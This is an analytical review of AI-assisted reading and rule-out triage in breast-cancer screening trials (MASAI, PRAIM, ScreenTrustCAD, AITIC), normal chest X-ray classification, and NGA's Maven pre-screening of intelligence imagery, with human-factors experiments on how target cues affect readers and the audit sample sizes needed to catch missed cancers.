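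No group in the trial had one reader working without CAD, so the trial does not directly measure how much the software helped. According to Cardiovascular Business' *Radiology*, a news report on a follow-up paper, double reading typically finds 4% to 13% more cancers than single reading. If that held here, one unaided reader would have found about 176 to 191 cancers, and CAD would have added between 7 and 22. The 7.6% gain in the American study that recorded decisions before and after the prompts is near the middle of this range in percentage terms.

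The published sensitivity of 87.2% for a single reader with CAD is not comparable to the American figures, although it looks similar, because Gilbert's team calculated it as a share of the cancers that either method found, leaving out those that both missed. The two methods can still be compared fairly with each other, since including the missed cancers would lower both sensitivities without reversing their order.

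### Why registries cannot isolate timing

The consortium's researchers compared CAD with no CAD. To measure the effect of timing, they would have needed to know which radiologists finished an unaided reading before looking at the prompts and which looked early. The registries recorded whether a facility or radiologist used CAD, not when the marks appeared on the screen.

Facilities also chose whether to adopt CAD, and payment influenced the choice. In 2001, radiologists used CAD for less than 5% of American screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, increased its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used CAD for 74% of the screening mammograms that Medicare covered. Facilities that responded to this incentive may have differed from the others in staff, equipment and patients.

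In the later analysis, 73% of the mammograms read with CAD came from women who had been screened about a year earlier, compared with 58% of those read without it. Radiologists detect a smaller share of cancers in women who had a recent mammogram, probably because new tumours have had less time to grow. This difference alone would make sensitivity look lower with CAD. The researchers adjusted for it, but could not adjust for radiologists' experience or rule out that radiologists used CAD more often on difficult mammograms.

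Comparing each radiologist's readings with and without CAD removes fixed differences in skill, but other differences remain. A radiologist might have used CAD at one hospital and not at another, with different patients and a different workload. The earlier analysis, which compared readings before and after adoption, has a similar weakness because other things at a facility can change in the year it adopts CAD.

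### Competing explanations

Poor software explains much of the disappointment. The consortium's researchers calculated that even if CAD raised sensitivity by 20%, radiologists would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each additional cancer found. Some false marks will lead to unnecessary recalls, as happened at the seven facilities that introduced the ImageChecker. The software also tended to miss the same cancers that readers missed, which limited how many more it could help them find. But poor software cannot explain a fall in sensitivity, because weak prompts shown after a full first reading should not make a radiologist miss cancers.

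Radiologists may also have become used to dismissing certain kinds of prompt, and dismissed correct ones along with the false ones. This would reduce the benefit of CAD without removing its effect on other decisions. It is more plausible than that they ignored the prompts altogether. Ignoring them all would fit the later analysis, in which recall rates barely changed, but not the earlier one, in which they rose by nearly a third. The reading times and the British observations are also evidence against radiologists having ignored every prompt.

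A weaker first reading could explain both the lack of benefit and the lower sensitivity among the 107 radiologists. It could also explain why CAD looks better in studies that compare decisions before and after the prompts. In the study of 21,349 mammograms, the baseline was the 105 cancers found on the first reading. If radiologists who were not expecting help would have found 113, CAD added nothing. The contrast between these studies and the registry comparisons is only suggestive, because the latter have many other possible sources of error.

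Radiologists could also have missed cancers for other reasons. If they opened the prompts early, the marks may have drawn them away from the rest of the image, and if they read in the prescribed order, they may have dropped a correct finding when no prompt appeared. Among the 107 radiologists, specificity was slightly higher with CAD (90.7% against 89.6%) and sensitivity was lower, as would be expected if the absence of a prompt made them less willing to recall patients. This resembles what happened when British readers used CAD on a set of cancers that the software had mostly missed. In the British observations, readers said that the absence of a prompt reassured them and complained that too many prompts were distracting.

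Requiring radiologists to record their first decision would help a clinic test these explanations, because the clinic could see whether they later withdrew correct findings. Alberdi and colleagues propose occasionally adding made-up cases with wrong CAD results to the normal workload, to keep readers from trusting the software too much. If other radiologists read the same cases without CAD, the results would also show how many cancers radiologists miss on the first reading when they expect help.

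## Screening trials in which software decides who reads an image

When software sorts mammograms before anyone opens them, the process does not depend on radiologists following a prescribed order, but a sorting error can mean that fewer people, or none, read a mammogram that shows cancer.

Screening programmes have tested four arrangements. In the Swedish MASAI trial, software decided whether one radiologist or two read each mammogram. In Germany's PRAIM study, software labelled some mammograms as normal, but radiologists still opened them. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, software replaced one of the two readers. In a Spanish trial called AITIC, radiologists did not read the mammograms that software rated low-risk.

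These arrangements are too different for an average to mean much. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 meta-analysis, pooled MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study of single reading, then advised against using the result because the trials addressed different questions.

### One reader or two

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden to either ordinary double reading of their mammograms or reading with AI. A computer made each assignment after staff had taken the woman's mammogram. Radiologists knew which group they were reading, and rolled a die before each session to choose it (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

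In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Radiologists could see the score before and during the reading. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the marks were hidden at first, and radiologists were instructed to turn them on at the end of each reading. MASAI therefore combined triage, an early cue about the whole examination, and second reading.

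The researchers deliberately showed the score early so that radiologists would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk mammograms and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. They called this a "beneficial bias". Laboratory experiments suggest that it could work, since people report more targets when they expect them to be common. But it could also make radiologists more likely to miss a cancer that the software has scored too low.

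*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers from two years of follow-up. The table combines the two reports.

| Measure | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
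| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists found 29% more cancers with AI (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) and did 44% fewer readings, with almost the same false-alarm rate in both groups. About 92% of the mammograms in the AI group had only one reader, so the software's help more than made up for the loss of most second readings.

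The trial cannot show how much of the gain came from the early score and how much from the late marks. Radiologists were told to recall every woman whose score was in roughly the top 1%, except for obvious false positives, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women.

The gain may also have grown as the trial went on. Among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found about 20% more cancers with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that this difference was not statistically significant. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to work with the software and came to trust it more. More trust helps when the software is right, but it could make radiologists less careful with mammograms the software scores too low.

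### Why interval cancers matter more than detections

Screening can find more cancers without becoming safer. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, so finding them raises the count without helping the women. The count also leaves out the cancers that radiologists missed, which is why interval cancers are a more direct measure of harm. Since MASAI assigned women at random, a large difference in interval cancers between the groups would probably be due to how radiologists read the mammograms.

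The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. The ratio of the rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the upper limit of 1.18 narrowly met that standard. The result makes a large increase in missed cancers unlikely but does not establish a decrease.

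Radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have surfaced within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, perhaps at a later stage, and others might never have caused harm. There were 23 more early (in situ) cancers and 53 more invasive ones. The number of low-grade cancers in the milk ducts, the kind most likely to be harmless, did not rise.

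The higher sensitivity is weaker evidence of safety than the number of interval cancers, because detecting more cancers raises sensitivity even if the extra cancers are harmless. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, sensitivity would still have been 78% with AI and 74% without it.

Interval cancers are an imperfect measure too, because many were not visible at the time of screening. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 119 interval cancers from a Swiss programme. Radiologists could see signs of cancer on 31% of the earlier mammograms. If the same was true in MASAI, about 29 of the 93 interval cancers in the control group had been visible at screening. An 18% rise in all interval cancers, the most the confidence interval allows, would mean about 17 more. If all 17 had been visible,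 the number of visible cancers missed would have risen by more than half.

The types of interval cancer are reassuring, although the numbers are small. With AI, 75 interval cancers were invasive and 38 were larger than 20 mm, compared with 89 and 48 without it. The results come from one screening round, with mostly experienced radiologists and one brand of software.

### A label before reading and an alert after it

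The PRAIM study tested an early cue and a late one in the same system. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists independently read each mammogram, and each could choose for every case whether to use a viewer with AI or an ordinary one.

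The AI viewer labelled the least suspicious mammograms "normal" in the worklist, before the radiologist opened them. It gave no warning at first for the most suspicious ones, but if the radiologist judged one unsuspicious, an alert called the "safety net" marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Unlike ordinary second reading, this system interrupted only when its result contradicted the radiologist's.

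The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the AI viewer. The software classed 3,959 of their mammograms as highly suspicious, but the alert appeared on only 2,233. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or 12% of all the cancers found in the group. About 38% of the recalls after an alert led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 14.5% of all recalls in the group.

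Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be too strong, because another radiologist read each mammogram and could have found some of them. Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and only follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer.

The "normal" label saved time. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on mammograms with the label and 67 seconds on the others. They still recalled 1,905 women with labeled mammograms and found cancer in 20 of them. That is about 94 false alarms for each cancer, fewer than the 111 that Fan and colleagues estimate are accepted in European double reading. By that standard, having people read these mammograms was worthwhile, not counting the time it took.

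The label may also have led radiologists to miss cancers. The software classed 154,891 mammograms in the AI group as normal, and radiologists found cancer in 1.3 per 10,000 of them. In the control group, where neither radiologist submitted a report through the AI viewer, the software classed 107,164 mammograms as normal and radiologists found cancer in 2.3 per 10,000. At the control group's rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 cancers instead of 20.

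The difference is barely significant, and the way mammograms entered the groups could explain it. The AI viewer lacked some useful functions, such as enlarging all four images at once. A radiologist who noticed something odd on a "normal" mammogram might have switched to the ordinary viewer, and that switch could have moved the case into the control group. Radiologists also recalled a slightly higher share of women with "normal" mammograms in the AI group than in the control group (1.2% against 1.1%), so the label does not seem to have made them generally reluctant to recall.

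The main weakness of the study is that radiologists could switch between viewers. Some used the AI viewer to read mammograms the software had classed as normal quickly, then changed viewers for the rest, which left more cancers in the control group. The raw cancer detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without. After adjustment for which radiologists read each mammogram and whether the software had classed it as normal, the rates were 6.7 and 5.7, a rise of 17.6% with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls did not increase.

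The adjustment therefore roughly doubled the apparent benefit. It moved the estimate in the expected direction, and a check using a placebo in place of the AI showed no sign of remaining bias. But random assignment would have made the adjustment unnecessary. More than half of the adjusted gain came from cancers in situ, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while the rise in invasive cancers was not significant. Eisemann and colleagues had no data on interval cancers when they published these results.

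### Software in place of one reader

In ScreenTrustCAD, the software could not influence the first readings. Two radiologists and the software each assessed mammograms from 55,581 women in Stockholm without access to the others' results (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). If any of the three flagged a mammogram as abnormal, two radiologists, who could see all the software's marks and scores, discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman.

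Because every mammogram had all three readings, the researchers could work out what would have happened with different combinations of readers.

| First readers | Sent to discussion | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and software | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| Software alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and software | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

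Replacing one radiologist with software increased the number of cancers found by 4% and reduced recalls by 4%. More mammograms went to discussion, where radiologists dismissed most of the software's false alarms. Dembrower and colleagues calculate that the change would save radiologists considerable time even if a discussion took five times as long as a reading.

The software alone flagged 19 of the cancers, and it marked the right place in every case. It might have led to more cancers being found if the radiologists in the discussion had not known that two colleagues had already judged those mammograms normal. Dembrower and colleagues think knowing this made the radiologists more inclined to dismiss the software's findings.

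The trial may also have made one radiologist plus software look better than it would in practice, because each radiologist knew that a colleague would read the same mammogram. A radiologist working with only the software may become more careful, or may rely on it and search less. The trial's design cannot measure this effect. It also cannot compare interval cancers between the combinations of readers, since any of the three readers could send a woman's mammogram to discussion.

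According to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*, several programmes in Sweden and Denmark already use AI, largely because they are short of staff, and trials are under way in Norway, Australia and the UK.

### Simulations of rule-out

If software alone had been the first reader in the Stockholm study, nobody would have looked at 94% of the mammograms. Radiologists found 23 cancers in those mammograms, or 9% of all the cancers. The software still matched two radiologists overall because it found other cancers that they had missed.

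Rule-out is usually less drastic. Researchers first tested it on old mammograms by removing those the software gave low scores and counting the cancers among them. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification* used 2,652 mammograms from earlier reader studies, about a quarter of them with cancer. *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence* and *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* used ordinary screening examinations, which in the second study came from Norway. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* used 114,229 mammograms from an American hospital system.

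| Mammograms | Share removed | Known cancers removed |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2,652 from reader studies | 17% | 1% |
| 2,652 from reader studies | 47% | 7% |
| About 9,600 from screening | 19% | 0 of 68 |
| About 9,600 from screening | 53% | 7 of 68 (10%) |
| 99,489 from Norway | 55% | 15 of 688 (2%) |
| 99,489 from Norway | 71% | 21 of 688 (3%) |
| 114,229 from the US | 36% | 49 of 864 (6%) |
| 114,229 from the US | 75% | 223 of 864 (26%) |

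The figures do not show which software is better, because the Norwegian total includes only cancers found by screening, whereas the American total also includes those that surfaced within a year of a negative mammogram. The American study also used a model designed to predict risk.

In *Identifying normal mammograms*, radiologists judged six of the seven cancers that the software had removed from the reading list to be clearly visible, and six appeared as masses with spiky edges, a typical sign of cancer. A radiologist might have caught most of them at a glance.

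In the American data, rule-out at the lower threshold would remove mammograms with 49 cancers from the reading queue, and radiologists had originally found 30 of those cancers. To break even, they would have to find 30 of the 129 cancers they had missed on the remaining mammograms. At the higher threshold, rule-out would remove mammograms with 141 cancers that radiologists had found and leave only 66 cancers that they had missed, so even perfect reading could not make up the loss.

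### The AITIC trial

The Spanish AITIC trial tested rule-out on 31,301 women who attended screening in Córdoba between March 2022 and January 2024. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, two radiologists read each examination without AI, and the same examination went through a parallel procedure with AI. In that procedure, the software classed examinations scoring 1 to 7 as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. MASAI used the same software, but a radiologist read every low-risk mammogram.

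The software removed 19,917 examinations, or 63.6%. The AI procedure still found 228 cancers, 15.2% more than the 198 found by ordinary double reading. But recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5% of women. This relative increase of 14.8% (95% confidence interval 9.0% to 20.6%) exceeded the 5% margin the researchers had set, so the procedure failed the test for recalls (cancer.fr's *Dépistage, diagnostic, pronostic*).

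The two procedures together found 252 cancers. Ordinary double reading found 24 that the other procedure missed, including 11 on examinations that the software had removed. Those 11 amount to about one known cancer for every 1,800 examinations removed. Most of them were subtle, and nine were on tomosynthesis scans, which made up less than half of all examinations.

Rule-out saved time but cannot add detections, so the gain must have come from the AI support on the remaining 11,384 examinations, or from radiologists reading them differently. If radiologists had read every examination with AI support, they might have found some of the 11 as well.

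The researchers know about those 11 cancers only because two radiologists read the removed examinations as part of the ordinary procedure. A programme that adopts rule-out to save work would stop those readings. The trial also can't show how many cancers both procedures missed. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the researchers called for more work on the legal and safety questions of leaving mammograms unread.

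### Normal chest X-rays

Chest X-rays also suit rule-out, because many show nothing wrong. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies, in which software removed between 15% and 99.8% of the images. Only two were prospective, one in Russia and one at a hospital in Singapore. The table shows these two and the two largest retrospective studies, with rates calculated from the counts in the review.

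| Study | X-rays | Share removed | Abnormal X-rays per 1,000 removed | Share of all abnormal X-rays removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Russia, preventive examinations | 575,549 | 54.8% | 0.9 | 0.1% |
| United Arab Emirates, visa screening | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 0.8 | 3.8% |
| India, general population | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 1.0 | 33.3% |
| Singapore, hospital patients | 20,944 | 28.6% | 50 | 2.4% |

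The first three studies had almost the same miss rate among the removed images, about one in 1,000. Yet the Indian software removed a third of all the abnormal X-rays, because there were few to begin with and it removed nearly every image. In Singapore, one in 20 removed images was abnormal, but these were a small share of all the abnormal X-rays because most of the hospital's X-rays were abnormal. A low miss rate among the removed images therefore doesn't guarantee that the software removes only a small share of the abnormal ones. A programme also needs to know how many abnormal images there were altogether.

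The Russian study, also led by Vasilev, is the only large one from routine practice, but its near-perfect result needs caution. The review counts all 260,058 retained X-rays as abnormal, with no false positives. That would mean 45% of people having preventive examinations had an abnormal X-ray, but the review gives the usual range as 1% to 20%. If 10% were abnormal, the 290 known misses would be about 0.5% of abnormal X-rays instead of 0.1%.

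Most of the studies grouped many conditions together, so a missed "abnormality" can be serious or trivial. Vasilev and colleagues consider the software ready for clinical use, but say that legal and regulatory barriers often prevent its use and that comprehensive trials under real conditions are still scarce.

### Dividing the images between software and people

Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol argued in 2025 that software and radiologists should have separate roles instead of both interpreting the same images. In one version of their proposal, software would handle some cases alone and radiologists would handle others. *A novel statistical framework* similarly argues for giving each the work that suits its strengths.

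One argument for letting software decide who reads an image is that people often combine AI predictions badly with their own judgment, as Agarwal and colleagues found with chest X-rays. If software and radiologists work on different images, its prompts cannot distract radiologists or lead them to dismiss a correct finding. Another argument is that radiologists could spend more time on the images that need it, since most screening images contain no target.

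The trials support part of this argument. In MASAI and AITIC, programmes detected more cancers while radiologists did far fewer readings. But radiologists in both trials also had AI support on the images they read, so neither trial tested a complete separation of roles. ScreenTrustCAD came closer because radiologists did not see the software's findings until the discussion, but both radiologists still read every image.

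One objection is that software and people miss some of the same cancers. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the software flagged 25% of future interval cancers and marked the exact spot in 58% of those, or about 15% of the total. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* studied patients with earlier breast surgery or clips left by a biopsy. The software located only three of the 18 cancers that screening had missed, and gave eight of the 18 a low risk score. If radiologists would also have missed a cancer, rule-out does no extra harm at that screening, but radiologists who check later are likely to miss it too.

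Performance can also drift as equipment, patients or software change. Dembrower and colleagues set their threshold on old mammograms to raise detection by 2%, but the actual increase was larger. The error was harmless, but detection could as easily have fallen short of the target. They warn that no quality-assurance protocols exist to detect and correct such drift. In MASAI, the makers had calibrated the software to give about a tenth of mammograms the top score, but only 7.2% received it.

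A software update can change which images people read even if the threshold stays the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of the software on the same screening programme's mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers given the top score stayed at about 45%. The update therefore improved agreement with radiologists without much improving detection of the cancers they miss. PRAIM's developers updated their AI models three times during the study.

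Rule-out also leaves no human opinion about the images it removes. In PRAIM, radiologists' reports supplied some of the labels that developers used to train the software. If people stop reporting on low-scoring images, developers will have fewer independent labels for finding and correcting the errors that make the software discard cancers. Hospitals will also lose the comparison that revealed the 11 cancers in AITIC. Dembrower and colleagues add that leaving most mammograms unread raises questions about medical responsibility and the training of radiologists.

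### Checking the discarded images

A programme can check for cancers in the images its software discards in two ways. It can record every discarded image and compare the records with later cancer diagnoses. This costs little and can reveal cancers that radiologists would also have missed, but it takes years, and by then the programme may be using different software. Alternatively, radiologists can read a random sample of the discarded images straight away.

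Such audits already exist for human readings. *Evaluation of a population-based breast cancer screening in North China* describes a programme in which experts reviewed a random 1% of negative results. A sample this small would reveal very little about rule-out. In AITIC, it would have contained about 200 of the discarded examinations and had only a 10% chance of including any of the 11 known cancers.

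The sample size depends on the miss rate, r, meaning the share of discarded images that contain a target. If a programme reads n of them at random, the chance of including at least one target is:

Chance of at least one target = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, n must be about 3/r. If the auditing radiologist recognises only a share s of the targets, n rises to about 3/(r × s). The last column of the table uses an invented s of 80%.

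| Miss rate among discarded images | Images to read if the auditor finds every target | Images to read if the auditor finds 80% |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 500 | 1,500 | 1,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,700 |
| 1 in 1,800 (known rate in AITIC) | 5,400 | 6,800 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 | 18,700 |

At the AITIC rate, a programme would have to read more than a quarter of its discarded examinations to be fairly sure of finding even one cancer. At the 39 seconds that radiologists in PRAIM spent on "normal" mammograms, 6,800 readings would take about 74 hours, which is manageable for a large programme. If the audit finds no cancers, the programme can be 95% confident that the true rate is below the rate it used to set the sample size.

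Detecting that the software has got worse takes many more images. Suppose the normal rate is one cancer in 1,800 discarded images and the programme wants to know if it doubles. In a sample of about 16,300 images, an auditor who missed nothing would expect to find nine cancers at the normal rate and 18 at the doubled rate. If the programme raises an alarm at 15 or more, it has a 79% chance of catching the change and a 4% chance of a false alarm. An auditor who found only 80% of the cancers would need about 20,400 images, slightly more than AITIC discarded in 22 months. Small programmes would have to pool their audits, and the software might change again before they had enough images.

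Sampling more heavily just below the threshold would make an audit more efficient. In the American data, the 11,287 lowest-scoring mammograms included three cancers, or one in about 3,800. The next 29,840, up to the lower of the two thresholds, included 46, or one in about 650. The programme would still have to sample some of the lowest-scoring mammograms, because otherwise the audit would never find the cancers among them.

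Radiologists who audit a sample of the images the software has discarded should not know which images those are. A radiologist who opens a folder of supposedly normal mammograms has reason to read quickly and expect to find nothing. If the sample were mixed into the ordinary worklist without scores or labels, radiologists would read those images as carefully as any others.

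## Machine pre-screening of military and intelligence imagery

The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery from satellites and aircraft, receives more data than its analysts can process. The amount could triple within five to ten years, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. Software screens the images first because many would otherwise go unread. In breast screening, by contrast, people were already reading every mammogram when software was introduced, so rule-out reduces the number of human readings.

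This changes how good the software has to be. Suppose 100 of a day's 10,000 images show a target, and analysts have time to open 1,000. If they chose images from their own knowledge of the region, they might open 30 of the 100 and find the target in 80% of those, or 24 targets. If software ranked the images and put 60 of the 100 among the first 1,000, the same analysts would find 48 targets at the same 80% rate.

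In this invented case, the software doubles the number of targets found, even though it leaves 40% of them in images that analysts never open. Software that did this would be unacceptable in breast screening. Even if early prompts made analysts search so badly that they found only half the targets in the images they opened, they would still find 30, compared with 24 without the software. However, the software may have ranked some of those 24 too low to be opened.

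### What the software does at NGA

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when it had too few people to look at its drone video and satellite photographs. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* recounts that the software was meant to make a first pass and help people decide what to look at. NGA now runs the part that analyses imagery, called NGA Maven. It had 20,000 active users by May 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025).

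NGA Maven both ranks images and marks objects in them. It detects and identifies objects in images and video, and NGA uses the results to alert analysts to unusual or significant activity. An analyst who opens an image because of an alert already knows that the software detected something in it. Second reading, in which the analyst reads the image before seeing the detections, would require someone to hide the detections at first and mix in images without any.

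An official quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence* says that all the collected data goes through the models. The models produce millions of detections a day, and NGA uses AI to sift those too (MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* (2025)). Spending ten seconds on each of two million detections would take about 5,600 hours, a full day's work for about 700 analysts. Analysts therefore probably never see some of the objects the models mark.

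NGA does not explain in its overview what happens to an image in which the software detects nothing. Its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said that analysts had sorted through 40% more imagery in a year with the software's help, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*. People may have looked at 40% more images, or the software may have dismissed many of them. Even if people looked at them all, they would need gains of 40% a year for more than three years to keep up with a tripling of the data.

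These figures measure volume, and the official in The Cipher Brief judged a year by how quickly the agency ran its models on new data. Neither measure would get worse if the software missed more targets. To estimate how many targets go unseen, outsiders would need to know what share of images nobody opens and how many of those contain a target.

NGA also issues some products with no human involvement. In June 2025, Whitworth said that a standard label now indicates when a product "has not been touched by human hands". The label shows whether a machine only distributed the product or also did the "exploitation", the work of extracting information from the image. If a machine did both, the recipient may be the first person to see the result.

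Whitworth also said that people may need to double-check the software in work such as warning and safe navigation. Perhaps the unreviewed products serve other purposes, but he did not identify them or say how many NGA issues. The label may make a recipient question a detection. It is much less useful when the software misses a vehicle, because the recipient has no mark to question.

In DoD OIG's *Project Announcement* (2024), the Defense Department's inspector general said it would assess how effectively NGA had brought Maven into its work. The resulting report, Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* (2026), is classified, and so is its only recommendation. Outsiders therefore have nothing like the FDA summaries that give miss rates for mammography software.

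Use of the wider Maven Smart System, which combines many kinds of military data, is still growing. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. If more units rely on the same detections, one unit is less likely to notice what the software missed for another.

### Experiments with marked targets

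Military researchers have tested target-marking software on people for decades. *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) describes an experiment by Entin, Entin and Serfaty (1996) in which people looked for target silhouettes in distorted scenes. The software put squares around suspected targets. Depending on the version, people could ask for the closest match for each square, the closest match with a confidence rating, or the three closest matches.

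The software marked 90% of the targets, with a false-alarm rate of either 10% or 40%. People did better with the software than without it in every version. The list of three matches helped most when false marks were rare and least when they were common. The experiment varied the software's accuracy and the information it offered, but not the timing of the squares.

In another experiment that See and colleagues review, people had between two and eight seconds to identify a ship with the software's suggestion in front of them. The time limit made no difference to their accuracy. The experiment did not test whether people should see the suggestion before or after forming a view.

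See and colleagues' own experiment used radar images of a Scud missile launcher parked near two other vehicles. Twelve volunteers at an American air force base, none with operational experience of radar, had to click on the launcher. They saw 180 images with four boxes marking suspicious spots and the same 180 without boxes. The boxes appeared with the image, but people could switch them off and on. The results are averaged regardless of how each person used the switch.

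People found the launcher in 79% of images whether or not the images had boxes, and took about the same time either way. They were more confident with boxes, at 4.4 on a six-point scale, than without them, at 4.1. The results varied with what the boxes had marked.

| Vehicles marked | Launcher found | Seconds per correct answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| No boxes shown (all 180 images) | 79% | 5.5 |
| None of the three | 71% | 8.3 |
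| Launcher and one other | 80% | 5.0 |
| All three | 88% | 4.2 |

See and colleagues conclude that people do worse with entirely false boxes than with none. The comparison is weak because the 79% covers all the images, while the 71% covers only the 60 on which the software failed, which may have been harder for people too. The table could look the same even if the boxes had no effect, as long as people found the launcher more easily in images where the software had marked more vehicles. Comparing results for the same 60 images with and without boxes would settle the question.

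In *The effects of the reliability of an automatic target recognition system*, Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2015) tested 12 expert radar analysts from the Israeli Air Force. Each image contained 10 to 18 objects, some of them targets, and red rectangles marked the objects chosen by the simulated software. The researchers told the analysts what share of the marked objects were real targets. For each level of reliability, the analysts also read unmarked mirror images.

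| Share of marked objects that were targets | Targets found, without / with marks | False alarms, without / with marks |
|---|---:|---:|
| 80% | 57.6% / 71.0% | 17.7% / 27.3% |
| 50% | 69.1% / 68.6% | 23.6% / 23.3% |
| 33% | 65.9% / 52.4% | 25.8% / 20.8% |

Reliable marks made the analysts more willing to call an object a target, and unreliable marks made them less willing. Setter and colleagues found that reliability did not significantly affect how well the analysts told targets from other objects. CAD had a similar effect on American radiologists, raising both their sensitivity and their recalls. The averages combine marked and unmarked targets, so analysts using the worst software may have rejected correct marks, overlooked unmarked targets, or both.

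Real software could easily be less reliable than the worst version in this experiment. If one object in 1,000 were a target, and the software marked 90% of targets and only 1% of everything else, about 8% of its marks would be correct.

### Targets that nobody expects

In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), 16 military personnel piloted an unmanned aircraft and searched the terrain for camouflaged targets. Cues pointed to some of the targets and were either always right or right 75% of the time. The cues helped participants find expected targets but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. Both effects were smaller with the less reliable cues.

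Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, found that people noticed more unexpected targets beside a cued object when the cues were sometimes wrong. This agrees with the letter-search experiment, in which people stopped searching early only when the circles were reliable. Yeh's result is also the closest military evidence to the medical findings on unmarked tumours.

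Warden, Wickens and colleagues, in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, use a simple model that helps explain the danger. Suppose a person checks objects one at a time and spends T seconds on each. On average, they come to the target after checking half of the n other objects, and they need a further a seconds to confirm it and respond:

Search time without a cue = a + nT/2

Search time with a correct cue = a + T

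The cue saves time because the person no longer checks the other objects. If one of those is a second, unmarked target, the person loses the chance to find it.

In Warden and colleagues' experiment, 56 people wearing augmented-reality headsets searched a room for one object among 48. Location cues, such as an arrow pointing at the object, helped more than a picture of it. But in a group whose cues were wrong 17% of the time, the most effective cue was also the one people most often followed without checking.

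None of these experiments varied when the cue appeared. Other studies have varied how the marks look (*Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022)) or whether soldiers search by day or night (*Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*). In a direct test, analysts would see the same images with marks from the start, with marks only after a first answer, and with no marks. Researchers would count marked and unmarked targets separately. Most of the images would have to contain no targets, whereas every image in See and colleagues' experiment contained a launcher.

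### How far the medical findings carry over

The medical findings on how prompts affect readers probably apply to analysts, because they also look for rare targets under a heavy workload. The experiment with unmanned aircraft suggests that cues draw analysts' attention away from other targets too. Ranking may partly offset this by raising the prevalence of targets in the images people open, from 1% to 6% in the invented example.

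The medical findings on which order is best are harder to apply to military imagery, partly because delays have different consequences. A hospital that reorders its queue still has someone read every scan. But a mobile missile launcher can drive away within three to five minutes of firing, according to See and colleagues. If its image is low in the queue, an analyst may open it after the launcher has gone, and the low ranking then does as much harm as discarding the image.

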